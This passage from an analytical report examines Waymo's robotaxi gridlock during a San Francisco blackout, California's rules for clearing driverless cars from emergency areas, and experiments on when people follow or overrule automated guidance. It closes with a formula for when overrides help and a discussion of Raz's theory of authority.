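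Waymo had a telephone hotline for emergency services, but it was overloaded too. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One of the calls lasted 53 minutes. In the end the mayor contacted the company himself.

A few people with no other duties could have promptly answered all thirty-one calls made over the five hours. But Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. If the same staff were handling both, a dispatcher calling about a blocked fire engine was competing for their time with requests from hundreds of cars waiting to cross a junction.

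### A novel challenge or bad management?

Waymo described the blackout to the commission as a "novel challenge" and blamed the gridlock mainly on the power cut and the dead signals. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, however, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, explains that such cars often stop and request help when uncertain, and that the requests had overwhelmed the company's capacity to respond. On that account, the cars worked roughly as designed, and the failure was in how the company managed the fleet.

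The two explanations give the same mechanism but differ over whether Waymo should have been ready for it. The company's case on readiness is fairly weak, because power cuts are common enough and San Francisco has been preparing for a major earthquake for years. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith notes that he and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that allowed for "overwhelmed remote assistants".

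Waymo's decision to keep its cars running is easier to defend for the early afternoon. The cars were coping, and withdrawing them at noon would have left people without rides while other transport in the city was also disrupted. After five o'clock, the growing queue clearly showed that the fleet was in difficulty. Only Waymo could see that queue, but it took almost an hour to suspend the service. Grenfell's control room had a similar problem because information arrived one call at a time and nobody was assigned to look at the calls as a whole.

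Smith wrote before Waymo had explained what happened, and he labelled some of his ideas as speculation. He suggested that wireless links might have failed, or that the cars might have rejected remote staff's recommendations. He also suspected that driverless car companies are bad at ranking and assigning requests when overloaded, which could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo later described a backlog, which is consistent with this last suggestion but equally consistent with a simple staff shortage.

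Smith had also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Suppose three are standing nose to tail at a junction. A remote assistant who clears the third car first wastes her time, because it can't move until the first two have gone. Answering the first car first would be a gain from coordination, like letting the people nearest a fire use the stairs first. Smith thinks this may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent, because it requires knowing which car is stuck behind which.

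Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. Staff can now mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there register the outage as the cause of the dark signals and request help less often. At the March hearing, the company apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a way to prioritise urgent problems.

Marking a district is central guidance that addresses the cause of the queue by letting each car decide more for itself. But if somebody marks the wrong district, every car there may be too quick to treat a signal it can't see properly as dead. The danger depends on how much weight the software gives to the mark, though the risk is probably worth taking if cars still stop at the junction before they cross.

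Outsiders can't easily judge whether the changes would be enough in an earthquake, because Waymo wouldn't tell the supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car. Waymo also told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for new rules to address. The city disagrees and wants companies to draw up emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and to test the plans in joint exercises.

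### What regulators found later in 2026

In July the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration identified "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, and asked operators to find a solution. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports this and a case in Austin, Texas, where a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. That month, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of power in Fourth of July traffic and had to be towed.

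California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made the harshest finding in November, about freeway driving rather than the blackout. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred the company from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

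In December the cars had asked for help too often, but on the freeways they kept driving when cones or a police car should have stopped them. A general instruction to be more cautious, or less, would therefore have made one of the problems worse. Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. It stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states as well, though its taxis continued to run on ordinary streets.

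### Ordering driverless cars out of an area

Since 1 July 2026 a California law has let emergency officials order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. The text, published by FindLaw, gives this power to officials including dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and other first responders. An official can describe the area by a street address, a junction or a set of coordinates, and must say how long the order will last, but can extend it later. The law defines an emergency broadly, as a sudden event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

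Other parts of the law deal with cars that are already in the way. The main duties are narrower than they may sound.

| Subject | What the company must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to leave or avoid an area | Direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes | How soon the cars must be gone |
| Emergency telephone line, and a voice link in each car | Connect an official to a remote operator within 30 seconds | How soon the operator must solve the problem |
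| Manual override | Give police and firefighters access to it, and train them | What to do with a car that has no override system |

The operator who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

The two-minute rule is the easiest to misread. The law requires the company only to tell its cars to leave the area and not to enter it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a press release about the regulations that implement the law, states that cars inside the area "must exit" and that no more may enter. An earlier draft of the regulations, quoted in California DMV (2026), would have prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that gave the order allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went further than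 the law, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department agreed and narrowed the rule.

There is a reasonable argument for the weaker version, since a car boxed in by other traffic can't leave in two minutes. But under it, a company may meet its legal duty while its car is still blocking a fire engine. The department says it may restrict or suspend the permits of companies whose cars break an order, depending on the circumstances.

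The new rules would have required Waymo to direct its cars away from Grant Avenue by 5:34, nine minutes before dispatchers called about the car blocking the street. That would have helped if the car had not yet arrived. If it was already there, waiting for a remote assistant, telling it to leave would have worked only if it could move without the assistant's answer. The 30-second rule would have been more useful, because a dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53.

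### Mistaken orders, passengers and lost connections

If a dispatcher types the wrong street, the law gives the company no way to question the order before passing it on, and two minutes would leave little time for a discussion. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required officials to tell the company as soon as practicable once the situation was over, but the final law does not. A mistaken order may therefore stay in force until it expires, unless the official withdraws it.

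Another danger is that someone could forge an emergency order. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks and false commands, but those standards cover commands to the car, and an emergency order goes to the company first. Officials who want to use the system must also notify each company, which then has up to 30 business days to explain how to send a message. This should make it harder for a stranger to send a false order, but it may also prevent an official who first contacts a company during a fire from sending a real one.

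Most mistaken orders would do little harm, since some people would just miss a taxi ride. Mistakes are more serious when people need the cars to escape. The law doesn't distinguish between a car with passengers and an empty one, or between a car passing through and one coming to pick somebody up. During a wildfire, an order to avoid a district would clear the road for fire engines and for residents who drive, which is what planners want from a phased evacuation. It would also keep out a taxi called by a resident who has no other way to leave by car. An official could draw the area more narrowly or make an exception, but nothing in the law prompts her to.

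The DMV's regulations require driverless taxis to give passengers a way to talk to remote staff if something goes wrong. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars froze mid-ride during the blackout. Waymo advises passengers in this situation to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, but lets them decide to get out. Leaving that decision to them is sensible because they can see whether there is fire or fast traffic outside.

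The rules are vaguest about what happens when communications fail. Companies must monitor the link to each car through a redundant network and describe to the DMV what the car can do if the link weakens or disappears. The regulations don't prescribe what the car should then do, beyond a general requirement that it be able to stop safely after a failure, out of the traffic lanes where practicable. Without a link, an order to leave an area can't reach the car, and the operator who answers the emergency line can't move it.

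The city's filing describes firefighters first trying hand signals, then speaking to the company through the car's microphone, and getting control only when the company releases it. If that remains the procedure, manual override also depends on the car's connection to the company. Otherwise, it might still work without one, since an officer beside the car could turn the steering wheel by hand. The voice link may also face a legal challenge, because lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech think it may intrude on vehicle design, which federal regulators control.

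### Use so far

No order under the new law seems to have been reported in the news by mid-November 2026, though a dispatcher could easily have sent one without reporters noticing. The best evidence is from voluntary messages that San Francisco sent before the law took effect. On 8 June 2025, the city told driverless car companies several times to avoid certain areas. Dispatchers still had to call Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and SFMTA says the company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. On the night of the blackout, the two messages about the Grant Avenue fire did not keep the street clear either.

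Those messages had no legal force, but companies now have more reason to comply. From July 2028 another California law, Senate Bill 1246, will let local authorities penalise a company whose car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes, according to Engadget. Most obstructions will probably be shorter than that, though half an hour is a long time for a patient in an ambulance. The law may do more good by requiring companies to tell local authorities, during a system-wide failure, where their cars are and what state they are in. San Francisco's dispatchers could not find this out while they were on hold.

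## Experiments on people who follow or overrule machines in emergencies

California requires driverless taxi companies to give police and firefighters access to a manual override, and F-16 pilots can switch off the computer that pulls their jet out of a dive. These overrides help only if the people using them can tell when the machine is wrong. People can make mistakes by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice.

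The first error is automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes between errors of commission, in which somebody follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which somebody fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a pilot may assume there is no danger because the collision warning system is silent. The paper also discusses the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was wrong.

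The second error, rejecting good advice, is also common, and many airline pilots may be making it when they don't follow collision warnings. Avoiding one error tends to produce more of the other. Suppose a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100, and its user rejects half of the bad advice and a tenth of the good. Even if she finds the right answer every time she rejects bad advice, she corrects five mistakes and makes nine new ones. An experiment that measures only one kind of error can therefore make always obeying the machine, or always rejecting its advice, look like good judgment.

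### Following a robot through smoke

A staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology provided striking evidence of automation bias in an evacuation. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether 26 people would follow a robot after half of them had seen it perform badly.

In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side first led each volunteer to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it and, when it was meant to perform badly, steered it into the wrong room and twice round in a circle. The volunteers did not know what the study was about. While they sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up, pointing towards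 an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including those who had seen it make mistakes, whom the researchers had expected to refuse. The researchers then tried other kinds of failure on small groups, since only 16 of the 42 volunteers remained. In one test, they told several people that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Most people still didn't leave by the safe way they had come in, and some of them headed for the dark room.

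The main result is weaker evidence of bad judgment than it first appears. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the familiar way out led through smoke, so some people might have gone the same way without a robot. The experiment compared a competent robot with an incompetent one but had no group without a robot, so it can't show how many would have. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still direct people to an exit correctly. The dark room is a better test of whether people notice an error during the emergency itself, but very few people took part in that test.

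Thirteen people is also a small group. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had made mistakes, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about 5% of the time.

Nobody knows why the volunteers complied. The researchers' suggestions, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, include that the volunteers felt no real danger, were being polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. *The Development of Overtrust*, a psychological analysis of trust in robots, suggests instead that feeling in danger may make people more willing to hand responsibility to a machine. If the researchers are right, the experiment is weak evidence of how people behave in real fires, but if danger does have this effect, people in a real fire might trust a faulty robot even more than the volunteers did.

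People were much warier of a robot on a computer screen. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Alan Wagner, who had worked on the 2016 experiment, describes a virtual version with remote participants. In one condition, a single robot led them all the way to an exit. In the other, several robots at fixed points directed them from one to the next. Some participants had seen a robot make mistakes earlier, and some saw a crowd running the opposite way.

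| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, an opposing crowd | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and an opposing crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

These participants did respond to evidence against the robot. When it led the way, a mistake or an opposing crowd deterred a minority of its followers, and the two together deterred most of them. But participants could not see which exit was safe, so the experiment measured whom they trusted, and a crowd can also be wrong. Wagner says that physical experiments intended to confirm his laboratory's simulations have had mixed results, so the virtual figures predict behavior in a real fire no better than the unanimous 2016 result does.

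Wagner wants evacuation robots to look and behave like authority figures, because many people assume an alarm is false and stay where they are. But his first principle is that a robot must do no harm, and he warns that one with an outdated map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. Giving a robot more authority makes this error more dangerous, because more people will follow it.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

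When someone's heart stops, the caller can keep blood moving by pressing on the patient's chest, but usually the dispatcher has to recognise the emergency first and explain what to do. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether software that listened to real emergency calls could help Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, recognise cardiac arrests.

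Every second, the software estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a set threshold, an alert was randomly either shown on the dispatcher's screen or hidden. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once.

Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were confirmed cardiac arrests that the ambulance crew had not witnessed. It detected 85.0% of them, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. It also raised far more false alarms. Scaled to 10,000 calls, of which about 66 would be cardiac arrests, the results look like this:

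| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 56 | 51 |
| False alarms | About 260 | About 40 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the calls that were not cardiac arrests, but there were so many of those calls that most of its alerts were false. In the group where dispatchers saw the alerts, 2,122 of 2,581 (82%) were false.

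Seeing the software's alerts made little difference to how often or how quickly dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests. The main comparison covered 654 confirmed arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them when the alert was visible and 90.5% when it was hidden, a gap that chance could easily explain. They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the software had raised its alert about 20 seconds earlier.

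The alerts may still have helped. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but this turned out to be impossible. The trial included only calls the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so following every alert could have added only 9.5 points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the actual difference runs from two points worse to seven points better. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests with the alert and 32 without it. If that difference is real, the alerts prevented about a quarter of the misses.

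Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the software, but ignoring it was more reasonable for dispatchers than that sounds. Across both groups, acting on every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but sent the full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more calls that were something else, or 28 needless responses for each extra arrest recognised. Alerts that would have changed what the dispatcher did were therefore wrong roughly 97% of the time.

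Obeying the machine may still have been right. A needless ambulance trip does far less harm than a missed cardiac arrest, and the extra responses would have sent out only 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens. The balance would be different if ambulances were scarce. The trial measured recognition and resuscitation instructions, not survival, so it doesn't show how many lives the extra ambulances would have saved.

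The trial had other weaknesses. The same dispatchers handled calls with the alert shown and calls with it hidden. They could have learned from the alerts and done better on calls where the alert was hidden, which would make the alerts look less useful. The researchers later said they should have trained the dispatchers more. Server failures left a quarter of the calls unprocessed, though these were spread evenly and did not affect the randomisation.

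### Choosing who gets the ambulance

A more recent trial in Sweden had a slightly better result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in which at least two adults with low-priority calls were waiting and one ambulance was free. Software estimated each patient's risk from details and notes recorded during the calls. In a random half of these situations, it marked the patient with the highest estimated risk. The dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided which patient would get the ambulance.

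The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later scored worst, or if the patients' scores were equal. Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the software's advice and 62.5% without it, a difference of about one correct choice in every 17 situations.

The evidence for this improvement is borderline. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, meaning no effect, to 1.63. The researchers had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Worse vital signs are a reasonable measure of who needs an ambulance sooner, but they don't show that the software improved anyone's recovery.

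The Swedish advice was probably easier to follow. The dispatcher had to put somebody first anyway, so following the software required no extra ambulance. A Copenhagen dispatcher who accepted an alert could end up sending two vehicles to a call she thought was less serious. The Swedish dispatcher also asked for the advice herself, by pressing a button when she was ready to choose. The trials differ in too many other ways to show that this explains the results.

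Dispatchers also had to leave out situations where other facts should decide the matter, such as when one patient was outdoors in the cold, already had medical staff beside him, or was much closer to the ambulance. Dispatchers therefore consulted the software only when they had no important information that it lacked. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means the trial did not test whether dispatchers overrule the software well when they do have such information.

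These seem to be the only two randomised trials in the field. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found 18. Two were randomised trials, one on recognising patients' conditions and one on ranking low-priority patients. They judged that one trial had a high risk of bias, had some concerns about the other, and saw no consistent improvement across the two. Eleven of the 18 studies developed a model and tested it on past records, but none of these tested its model on independent data from elsewhere. The Copenhagen software did about as well on live calls as it had on old ones, but researchers could not predict from the old recordings what dispatchers would do with its alerts.

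### Does a human's final say improve decisions?

Many more experiments have been done outside emergencies, and they suggest that the answer depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well the two performed together. In more than 95% of the human–AI combinations, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

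On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, letting a person decide lowered performance by 0.54 compared with using the AI alone.

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human oversight works worst where the machine most outperforms people, because people there are least able to spot its mistakes.

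This evidence applies only indirectly to emergencies. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices. The AI systems dated from 2023 or earlier, and as systems improve, the AI will presumably do better alone on more tasks. The averages also don't show how a person would cope with a rare, dangerous failure.

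People may also do badly in these experiments because they have no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 decisions and gave participants no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten studies included such feedback. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12 standard deviations, and in the rest they did worse by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

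The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its advice. With explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better than either alone (by 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback it did clearly worse (by 0.31). An explanation may make bad advice more convincing to people who never find out it was bad. Berger and colleagues point out that no study varied feedback experimentally, so another difference between the studies could be responsible.

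The time people have to decide can also affect whether they overrule a machine. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with ten seconds to decide disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time. With 25 seconds, they disagreed 67% of the time, which still left a third of the wrong predictions unchallenged. An extra 15 seconds would have been a trivial delay at Camp Mystic, but it is nearly half the time between a collision-avoidance command and the moment two airliners meet.

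That experiment is more useful here than most of the review that describes it. Domfeh and Dancy review 51 studies of people and AI in disasters. They set out to include only work with empirical evidence, but several of the systems they describe are conceptual proposals with no measured results. They call for testing in real conditions.

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) directly compares people with AI. An AI system and people with disaster experience made the same kinds of decision in sequence. They judged whether a social media post was informative, what kind of humanitarian problem it showed, and how severe the damage was in photographs taken from the ground, by satellite and by drone. At each step they could choose an answer or ask for more data. The researchers report that the AI was 38.93% more accurate than the people.

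The people made their decisions without help from the AI, so the study can't show whether they would have followed or overruled it. The comparison also probably favoured the software, because the correct answers were labels that annotators had given to images of past disasters, and the software had trained on the same collections. It could learn where those annotators drew the line between mild and severe damage, but an experienced volunteer might reasonably draw it elsewhere. Nobody in the study was making decisions during a disaster, when the most important post may not have been sent yet.

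### The right to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that classify emergency calls or that dispatch or prioritise police, firefighters and ambulances. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse their output.

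These duties have not started yet. They were due in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency dispatch.

Copenhagen's dispatchers could already disregard any alert, which is the central power that Article 14 requires. They still missed 22 cardiac arrests that the software had flagged on their screens. A right to override the software could not have prevented this, because the dispatchers' error was to reject good advice. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name but not this opposite error.

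These experiments barely address one good argument for the requirement, which is that people may catch a fault in the software. They mostly measure average accuracy while the software is working as intended. If an update made it misjudge every call from people with a certain accent, a dispatcher who could ignore the software might be the first to notice. Slightly worse decisions on ordinary days can be worth accepting to guard against an error repeated across so many calls. How much worse they can be depends on how often the software fails and how often people catch the failures, and neither trial was designed to measure those rates.

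The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The evidence supports this requirement more directly, because Blomberg and colleagues regretted giving so little training, and feedback seems to help people learn when to trust a machine. That feedback would need to be pooled across dispatchers, because with 28 needless responses for every extra cardiac arrest identified, a dispatcher who looked only at her own rejected alerts could go months without finding one that was right.

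## When central guidance should prevail

A dispatcher who is free to ignore her software will sometimes catch its mistakes and sometimes reject good advice. The same is true of a pilot who is free to ignore a collision warning, or a resident who is free to ignore the fire service's instruction to stay in her flat. Whether they should have that freedom depends on how often they do each and how serious the consequences are.

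### A test for overrides

Five quantities matter:

- c is the chance that the guidance is right.
- d is the share of wrong guidance that people on the spot correctly overrule.
- f is the share of right guidance that they wrongly overrule.
- G is the loss that a good override avoids.
- H is the loss that a bad override causes, including harm to other people.

The guidance is wrong in a share 1 − c of decisions. People on the spot correct a share d of those mistakes and avoid a loss of G each time. In the remaining share c the guidance is right, but they spoil a share f and cause a loss of H each time. Letting them override is therefore better than having everyone obey when

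(1 − c) × d × G > c × f × H

In an invented example, people face 1,000 decisions, with d at 60%, f at 10%, and G equal to H.

| | c = 95% | c = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that overrides rescue | 30 | 180 |
| Cases that overrides spoil | 95 | 70 |
| Bad outcomes if everyone obeys | 50 | 300 |
| Bad outcomes if people may override | 115 | 190 |

People judge equally well in both columns, but when c is 95% they can catch only 50 mistakes and could wrongly override 950 pieces of good guidance. If the losses are equal, overrides do more harm than good once c rises above d ÷ (d + f), or about 86%. At 95%, they do more good than harm only if G is more than about 3.2 times H. That may well be true in a fire, where people can die if they wrongly stay but may lose only a night's sleep if they leave needlessly.

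An individual can use the same figures. When the guidance is right 95% of the time, people override it 125 times and are right 30 times, so a typical person who decides the guidance is wrong is mistaken about three times in four. Leaving may still be the better choice if wrongly staying would be much worse than wrongly leaving.

The ratio of d to f, here six, measures how well people tell bad guidance from good. It is one for people who override at random. If both kinds of error cause equal losses, letting such people override helps only when the guidance is wrong more than half the time.

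These averages do not show the danger of an error that affects every case at once. Suppose all 1,000 decisions depend on a single instruction, which is right for everybody or wrong for everybody. If the instruction is right 95% of the time, overrides cause 100 bad outcomes in nineteen emergencies out of twenty. In the twentieth, they cut the number of bad outcomes from 1,000 to 400. Overrides still do more harm than good on average, but a city might reasonably accept that to limit the worst case.

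The formula also compares free choice with perfect obedience, which no rule achieves. Pilots, for example, comply poorly with collision-avoidance commands. Where people will override the system anyway, the case for permitting it depends on how much permission changes d and f.

### Asking for stronger evidence

An authority can also tell people what evidence justifies an override. Suppose residents may leave only if they see smoke or flames. They will miss more of the bad guidance, so d might fall from 60% to 40%, but they will also make far fewer needless departures, so f might fall from 10% to 1%. With c at 95%, overrides would rescue 20 cases and spoil about 10, so they are worth allowing even if the losses are equal.

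However, a reliable sign may come late. At Grenfell, the policy allowed residents to leave once smoke entered their flat, but by then the lobby outside could already be full of smoke. Waiting for a clear sign lowers f, but it can also lower G, because there is less left to save.

### Time, other people and old information

Time pressure tends to lower d, as in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, where people with less time caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. It also makes it harder to ask the centre before acting. At c = 95%, 125 people in the example want to override. If they all ask first, and the centre uses their information to answer correctly every time, it rescues 30 cases and spoils none. Asking first is then better than making everyone obey, as long as each wait loses less than 24% of G. When two airliners are 35 seconds apart, a wait may lose all of G, and waits lengthen when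 hundreds ask at once, as they did in Waymo's blackout.

Coordination mainly affects H. Suppose an unnecessary departure does one unit of harm to the person who leaves and four to the people she delays. At c = 70%, overrides prevent 180 units of harm and cause 350. Only 70 of those 350 fall on the people who override, so someone considering only herself would still conclude that overriding is worthwhile. Binding orders are most useful where unnecessary departures harm others this much more than they harm the people who leave. Correct overrides can also delay others, which reduces G.

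H also depends on how many people leave. The first ten people on an empty staircase delay nobody, so a needless departure at Grenfell did little harm to the neighbours, but one in a full World Trade Center tower could have done great harm.

Guidance also becomes less reliable with age. If c starts at 95% and falls by half a percentage point a minute, it drops below the break-even point of 86% after about 19 minutes. Central information is often old in a disaster. *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience* (Pak and Mostafavi, 2025) reports that reviewers of past disasters frequently blame late recognition of the damage, fragmented or contradictory information, and slow decision-making. Information from the scene is fresher but covers less, and it also goes out of date.

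### Why the reliability of guidance is hard to know

A good record raises c only if the new emergency resembles the old ones. Suppose stay-put advice is right for 99% of residents when a building's compartments hold and for 10% when they fail. If compartments fail in one fire in a hundred, c is about 98%. A commander who sees flames climbing the outside of the tower, and thinks there is now an even chance that the compartments are failing, should put c at about 55%. With the earlier figures for d and f and equal losses, letting residents override the advice becomes worthwhile once the chance of failure passes about 15%.

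Most records are also too short to justify universal obedience. If a good override prevents ten times as much harm as a bad one causes, universal obedience is better only when c is above 98.4%. Without other evidence, it would take about 180 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that guidance is that reliable. Few authorities have handled 180 emergencies of one kind, and the buildings, weather and equipment will have changed over that time.

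Pak and Mostafavi point out that disasters frequently exceed planners' models, so the most harmful effects may be ones nobody planned for. In *Adaptive Automation*, a 2020 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins similarly explain that power stations still need human operators because designers cannot foresee every event and somebody has to be the last line of defence when the automation fails.

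This is a good reason to distrust guidance in a novel emergency, but it isn't enough to justify relying on local judgment, because the people on the spot are new to the situation too, so d and f are as uncertain as c. It may be more useful to ask how low c would have to be for overrides to do more good than harm, and then whether anything people have seen makes such a value plausible.

### Raz's argument for obeying

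An authority can use the formula to decide when to permit overrides, but the formula doesn't settle whether a person has a duty to obey. Some philosophers think such a duty is impossible. Robert Paul Wolff argued that a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment, and so must never do something merely because an authority commands it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential reply. In Raz's *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the problem as what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that an authority should help people do what they already have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), revised in 2025, sets out its main parts:

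- The normal justification thesis holds that one party normally has authority over a person if she would comply better with the reasons that apply to her by treating its directives as binding than by acting on those reasons directly.
- The dependence thesis holds that directives should rest on reasons the person already has, such as staying alive and not trapping her neighbours.
- The pre-emption thesis holds that a directive replaces some of those reasons. She should not put it on the scales alongside them.

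Pre-emption guards against double counting. A resident may think that staying is dangerous because fires spread, but the fire service already considered that when it advised her to stay. If she weighs it again and leaves, she replaces the assessment she had reason to trust with her own.

A directive may also replace only some of a person's own reasons for acting. The encyclopedia gives the example of a manager whose instruction excludes an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous. Similarly, advice written years earlier for every tower block in London might not cover smoke in one corridor.

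Raz adds the condition that doing the right thing must matter more than deciding for oneself. Deciding for oneself might matter more when buying a present for a parent, where choosing a poor one could be better than letting a friend choose a good one. This condition rarely gives people grounds to disobey in an emergency, because few would accept a greater risk of death in order to choose their own escape route.

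On this view, authority varies from person to person. The same instruction could bind a resident who knows nothing about fires but leave her neighbour, a fire engineer who has examined the cladding, free to go. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, sees a deep tension in this, because each person's knowledge determines whether an instruction binds her, but the instruction is supposed to exclude her own reasons. The smoke, for example, is both evidence that the fire service may not know best and a reason to leave. A resident can't use it to judge the authority and then forget it when deciding what to do.

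Raz also requires that people can know the authority is legitimate, meaning that they can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, uses this condition to criticise his theory. The condition is demanding in an emergency, where even the commander may not know c. On Raz's own terms, a fire service that gives excellent advice may fail to bind residents if it gives them no way to tell that the advice is excellent.

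### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Critics of pre-emption ask how anyone can know when to make an exception to a directive. People who have to examine the facts of each case to find out whether the directive is wrong are doing the deliberation it was meant to spare them. Raz's main answer, according to the encyclopedia, is to override a directive only when it is clearly wrong and follow it otherwise.

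*The Morality of Freedom* (Raz, 1986) distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. A mistake is clear if a person can recognise it without redoing the reasoning behind the directive, and great if it is far from the right answer. A notice that directs people to a bricked-up staircase contains a clear mistake, but a small one if the next staircase is only a few steps away. A forecast that misplaces a hurricane's landfall by a hundred miles contains a great mistake, but not a clear one, because a resident could find it only by redoing the forecaster's work.

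In the formula, a clear mistake is one that people can catch without also rejecting much good guidance, so d is high relative to f. A great mistake makes G large. A rule telling people to disobey when the error would be disastrous would require them to judge how bad the error was, and frightened people would often get this wrong.

Raz's rule leaves serious mistakes uncorrected when they are not clear, and such mistakes can kill hundreds of people. In the South Tower, for example, almost nobody could have known that a second aircraft was coming. Finding these mistakes, when anyone can, is mainly a job for someone at the centre who has the time and information to redo the reasoning. People at the scene need only a short list of signs that they can recognise under stress, such as smoke entering the flat or water covering the road.

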